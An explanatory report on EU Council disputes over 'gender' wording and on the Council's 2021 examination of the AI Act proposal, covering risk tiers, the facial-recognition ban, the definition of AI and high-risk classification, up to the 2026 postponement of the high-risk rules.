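On 1 December 2020 Hungary and Bulgaria joined Poland in refusing to support Germany's text on gender equality in culture, so Germany had to publish it as presidency conclusions, according to Agence Europe's *Poland, Hungary and Bulgaria refuse to support EU Council Presidency conclusions*. Two weeks later the three governments also refused to support a text on gender equality in the EU's external relations, according to Agence Europe's *Bulgaria, Hungary and Poland again veto draft EU Council conclusions* (2020). Together they were one state short of a blocking minority.

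In November 2021 Poland again made an interpretive statement, this time on a text with "gender equality" in its title. In the Council of the EU's *Draft Council Conclusions on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Gender Equality* (2021), Poland said that it would read "gender equality" as equality between women and men, and "gender" elsewhere as "sex", citing treaty articles for each reading. Hungary also declared that it would interpret "gender" as "sex".

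Bulgaria gave a more specific legal reason in 2025, when the EU prepared its position on a Council of Europe recommendation on equality and AI. In the Council of the EU's *Council Decision on the position to be taken* (2025), Bulgaria cited two rulings of its Constitutional Court. The 2018 ruling found the Istanbul Convention's concept of gender incompatible with the Bulgarian constitution, and the 2021 ruling held that "sex" in the constitution has only a biological meaning. Bulgaria abstained, and Hungary opposed the decision, mainly because it disputed the legal basis. The Council of Europe has since adopted the recommendation, according to CADE's *Council of Europe adopts recommendations on AI equality*.

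The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, uses the term "gender equality". Article 95 encourages voluntary codes of conduct that address AI's effects on gender equality. Recital 48, part of the law's explanatory introduction, lists gender equality among the fundamental rights that the Charter protects, although the Charter refers to "equality between women and men".

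## The AI Act proposal and its first examination, April to June 2021

The Commission adopted its proposal for the AI Act on 21 April 2021 and published with it the list of high-risk uses that governments had been waiting for since the autumn. The Council received the documents the next day, according to the cover note on the European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021), and WP TELECOM began examining the proposal at once. By the end of June, the Commission had presented ten of the 85 articles in full, and parts of two others, to the working party. Delegations supported the general approach, but some thought the definition of AI was too broad, and many found the requirements for high-risk systems too vague.

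### What the Commission proposed

The *Explanatory Memorandum* to the European Commission's draft regulation names two legal bases in the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU. Article 114 allows the EU to harmonise national laws so that the single market works. The Commission relied on it because some member states were already considering their own AI rules, and a company selling one system in several countries might have faced different requirements in each. Article 16 concerns personal data, and the Commission used it only for the restrictions on biometric identification by the police.

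The single-market basis helps to explain why a law about fundamental rights looks so much like product safety law. The provider of a high-risk system, meaning whoever develops it and puts it on the market under its own name, would have to make sure it met the requirements, sign a declaration and attach the CE mark, which toys and machines also carry. Providers outside the EU would have the same duties if they sold their systems in the EU or if people there used the output. The proposal exempted AI that was exclusively for military purposes.

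The memorandum distinguishes three levels of risk. Sioli (2021), in *Proposal for an Artificial Intelligence Act*, a Commission presentation to COSI, the Council's committee on internal security, split the lowest level in two:

| Risk | Examples | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Social scoring by public authorities | Ban |
| High | Recruitment software, AI in medical devices | Legal if the system meets set requirements and passes an assessment |
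| Transparency | Chatbots, deepfakes | Legal if people receive notice that they are dealing with AI |
| Minimal | Most other AI | No new obligations |

A system could belong to both middle tiers at once. For everything below high risk, the Commission proposed voluntary codes of conduct. It had also considered a law that would only create a voluntary label and a law that would set mandatory requirements for all AI. The second would have been closer to what Access Now and EDRi wanted.

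The German presidency had avoided taking a side on banning facial recognition. The Commission now proposed to ban the police from identifying people remotely in real time in publicly accessible spaces, with three exceptions:

- searching for specific potential victims of crime, such as missing children;
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or safety, or a terrorist attack;
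- finding or prosecuting suspects of certain serious offences that carry a maximum sentence of at least three years.

A court or an independent authority would have to approve each use, normally in advance, and the exceptions would apply only in member states that chose to allow them by law. Police could still scan a city square for a suspect if the offence was serious enough and the other conditions were met. The ban did not cover searches of recorded footage, which would be classed as high-risk, or live identification by private companies, which data protection law already restricted.

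### How the Commission used the texts of 2020

The Commission presented its proposal as a response to requests from the European Parliament and the European Council. According to the memorandum, EU leaders had called for "a clear determination" of which applications were high-risk. Their actual request was for a "clear, objective definition". The Commission's paraphrase omitted "objective" and suited a list of uses better than the original wording.

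The European Commission also cited the German presidency's text on the Charter and repeated its five features of AI, including bias. The body of the memorandum called the document "the most recent Conclusions from 21 October 2020". The words "Presidency conclusions", which indicate that the Council had failed to agree, appear only in a footnote. The text lacked official status because Poland had objected, but the Commission used it much as it would have used Council conclusions.

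The same passage does not mention the June 2020 conclusions, which all 27 governments had approved. Perhaps the Commission preferred later, more specific texts.

The memorandum contains both expressions that had divided the Council. The Commission wrote "equality between women and men" when it listed Charter rights and "gender equality" when it referred to ordinary EU legislation.

### The working party's timetable

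The Portuguese presidency described the first two months of work in a progress report to Coreper dated 18 June (Council of the EU, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2021).

| Date | Meeting | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 22 April | WP TELECOM | First presentation of the proposal and the revised Coordinated Plan on AI |
| 6 May | WP TELECOM | Impact assessment |
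| 19 May | COSI | Commission briefing, with details on police and border control |
| 20 and 28 May, 9 June | WP TELECOM | Requirements for high-risk systems; transparency duties and codes of conduct; scope and the definitions of AI system, provider and user |
| 8 June | Workshop for member states | Regulatory approach, links with other EU laws, technical standards |
| 8 June | Justice and home affairs ministers | Police use of AI |

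The presidency did not specify which articles delegations discussed on each of the three days in May and June. The Commission had not yet presented in detail the list of banned practices or the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. Delegations in WP TELECOM were therefore discussing the requirements for high-risk systems before they had examined which systems would count as high-risk.

The presidency saw general support for the proposal's aims and for its approach in the parts discussed. This support committed governments to little, since they had sent very little written input and most stressed they would need time to form a position on such a technical text. The report names no delegations, so it does not show whether the 14 states that had warned against over-regulation were the ones raising concerns.

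According to the presidency, late translations were also why the Council had not yet consulted the European Economic and Social Committee and the European Committee of the Regions. The presidency expected to send the requests in the last week of June, although the Council's *Consultation of the European Economic and Social Committee by the Council* (2021) is dated 10 June. In the Parliament, the committee responsible had not adopted its report either.

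The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) collects written comments from 17 delegations, including Poland and Portugal, on Articles 1 to 29 and the first four annexes. The deadline for comments was 26 October.

### What counted as an AI system

Under Article 3(1), a program was an AI system if it met three conditions:

- its developers had used at least one technique from Annex I;
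- it could work towards objectives that people had set;
- it could generate outputs, such as content, predictions, recommendations or decisions, that influenced its environment.

Annex I listed machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based approaches such as expert systems, and statistical approaches, together with search and optimisation methods.

The wording resembles a definition the OECD adopted in 2019, which the European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021) quotes. The OECD added that AI systems operate with varying levels of autonomy. The Commission put this remark in recital 6 rather than in Article 3(1), so the article did not require any autonomy.

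Some delegations worried that the definition would catch traditional software and that the law would then apply where it was disproportionate. A simple example supports them. Suppose an ice-cream shop predicts its sales with the formula

sales = a + b × temperature

and a program chooses the numbers a and b that best fit last summer's figures. This is linear regression, one of the oldest methods in statistics. The shopkeeper sets the objective, and the prediction influences how much ice cream the shop orders, so the program is an AI system under the proposal.

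The shop would have no new obligations, because forecasting sales was not a high-risk use. But if an employer used a similar formula to predict how long applicants would stay in a job, and rejected those with low scores, the program would be high-risk, and its provider would have to document it, test it and make human oversight possible. The broad definition mattered mainly for software used for a purpose on the high-risk list.

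A program with fixed rules is harder to classify. For example, a delivery company's software might reject every applicant without a driving licence. An expert system can consist of many such rules, and Annex I did not specify how many a program needed to count as a logic-based approach. Member states raised a similar question in the Council of the EU's *The proposed AI Regulation* (2021), a list of questions prepared for a workshop that September. They asked whether a police tool would be high-risk if it used "fixed algorithms" to identify potential reoffenders and could not modify itself. The answer was probably yes, because predicting whether a person would reoffend was on the proposal's list of high-risk uses and Article 3(1) did not require a system to learn.

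The presidency recorded no reply from the Commission to the worry about breadth. But Sioli had told COSI that the aim was to cover all AI, including "traditional symbolic AI", which uses rules and symbols instead of learning from data. The Commission had good reason to include rule-based systems, because leaving them out would have exempted most AI in use at the time, according to its impact assessment. An applicant whom a program rejects unfairly is also no better off because a person wrote the rule. However, courts and authorities can read a written rule and apply existing discrimination law to it, and requirements for training data make little sense for programs that don't learn from data.

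Several delegations asked for a workshop where national and Commission experts could discuss the definition. One asked whether there was a precedent for putting part of a definition in an annex that the Commission could later amend on its own. Under Article 4, the Commission could update the annex's list of techniques, based on characteristics similar to those of the techniques already listed.

The Commission replied that the law had to keep up with technology and gave its proposal on markets in crypto-assets as an example. This was a weak precedent because that proposal had not yet been adopted. The Treaty also allows the Commission to amend only non-essential parts of a law in this way, and a government could argue that the definition of AI is essential to a law on AI.

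### What counted as high-risk

The proposal classified a system as high-risk in two situations. In the first, the system was a safety component of a product, such as a machine or a medical device, that already needed an independent assessment under EU law. In the second, it had a use listed in Annex III, which covered eight fields:

- biometric identification and categorisation of people;
- critical infrastructure;
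- education and vocational training;
- employment;
- access to essential private and public services and benefits;
- law enforcement;
- migration, asylum and border control;
- justice and democratic processes.

Only the listed uses within these eight fields counted as high-risk. The Commission could add uses within the fields, but not new fields. This partly answered the 14 states' fear that a fixed list would become outdated.

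The list met the leaders' request for clarity better than their request for objectivity. A company selling recruitment software could find its product on the list, which was easier than judging whether the risks were "significant", as the White Paper had required. The Commission chose uses whose risks had already materialised or seemed likely to do so soon, and Article 7 set criteria for adding others, including the degree of interference with fundamental rights. Both steps required judgements on which careful people could disagree. The category's size was also unclear, as the Commission estimated that between 5% and 15% of all AI applications would be high-risk.

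In WP TELECOM, many delegations found the requirements for these systems slightly vague. They wanted practical guidance on what it meant, for example, for providers to use suitable data and give users an appropriate degree of transparency.

The Commission replied that EU product laws usually work this way, with the law setting general requirements and technical standards filling in the details. It added that a chapter the working party had not yet discussed would clarify companies' obligations. Under this approach, the details can change without a new law, but companies cannot know exactly what to do until the standards exist. A standard for the strength of a machine part is also easier to write than one for the acceptable level of bias in a recruitment system.

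### The ministers' debate on police use

On 8 June, home affairs ministers discussed the proposal's effect on the police. The high-risk list covered many police tools, such as lie detectors, profiling and crime analytics.

Portugal's presidency prepared the debate with an outline of 12 May (Council of the EU, *High risk AI applications*, 2021) and a final paper of 31 May (Council of the EU, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). In both, it asked how proportionate the ban on real-time identification was and warned that the requirements could discourage the development of new police tools. Both papers quoted the 14 states, including Portugal, but did not mention the October text on the Charter. Statewatch, the civil liberties organisation that published the outline, objected to it in the headline *EU: Council sets the scene to weaken proposed safeguards*.

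In its final paper, the presidency also complained that the same tool could be high-risk for the police but not for a private company. For instance, software that detects deepfakes was listed as high-risk when used by the police, but a newspaper could use it without meeting the requirements. The difference is defensible because a mistake by the police can lead to an arrest.

Finally, the presidency asked ministers whether they were satisfied with the Commission's impact assessment or wanted more detail on the "critical implications" for their field. The fullest record of their answers is the Council of the EU's provisional *Outcome of the Council Meeting* (2021). Ministers generally welcomed the proposal, but a majority thought the Commission had not sufficiently assessed the critical implications for law enforcement and called for a more detailed assessment. Some delegations wanted the Council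 to consider separate legislation for police and justice. A number of them wanted the high-risk categories to depend more on the purpose and impact of a use and less on the technology or sector.

The presidency may have influenced the majority's answer, which repeats the wording of the question. But delegations in COSI had already made the same demand on 19 May, as the Council of the EU later confirmed, and the presidency's outline from before that meeting does not contain the question.

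Delegations in WP TELECOM had generally supported the same impact assessment's methods and criteria on 6 May. Ministries within the same government may have judged it differently, since telecommunications officials are not responsible for policing. The Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which reviews impact assessments, had also rejected an earlier version before approving a revised one in March 2021.

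The public summary, the Council of the EU's *Justice and Home Affairs Council, 7-8 June 2021* (2021), leaves out the majority's criticism and mentions only the ministers' wish for legal certainty and the protection of rights. The Council of the EU's *Draft Minutes* (2021) cover the exchange in one sentence. None of the three records names a country. Slovenia, which took over the presidency in July, responded to the ministers' call by planning an online workshop for 30 September.

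### The two definitions after 2021

The final law, Regulation 2024/1689, replaced the list of AI techniques with a requirement that an AI system infer from its input how to generate outputs. Recital 12 excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people, such as the driving-licence check. The Commission has since published guidelines on the definition, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. The law keeps both routes to high-risk status and the eight fields, but it exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk.

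In 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk rules through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, partly because the technical standards were late. The rules will apply to the listed uses from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026. Only one of the standards had appeared by the time of that update. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argued that the EU had only gained time.
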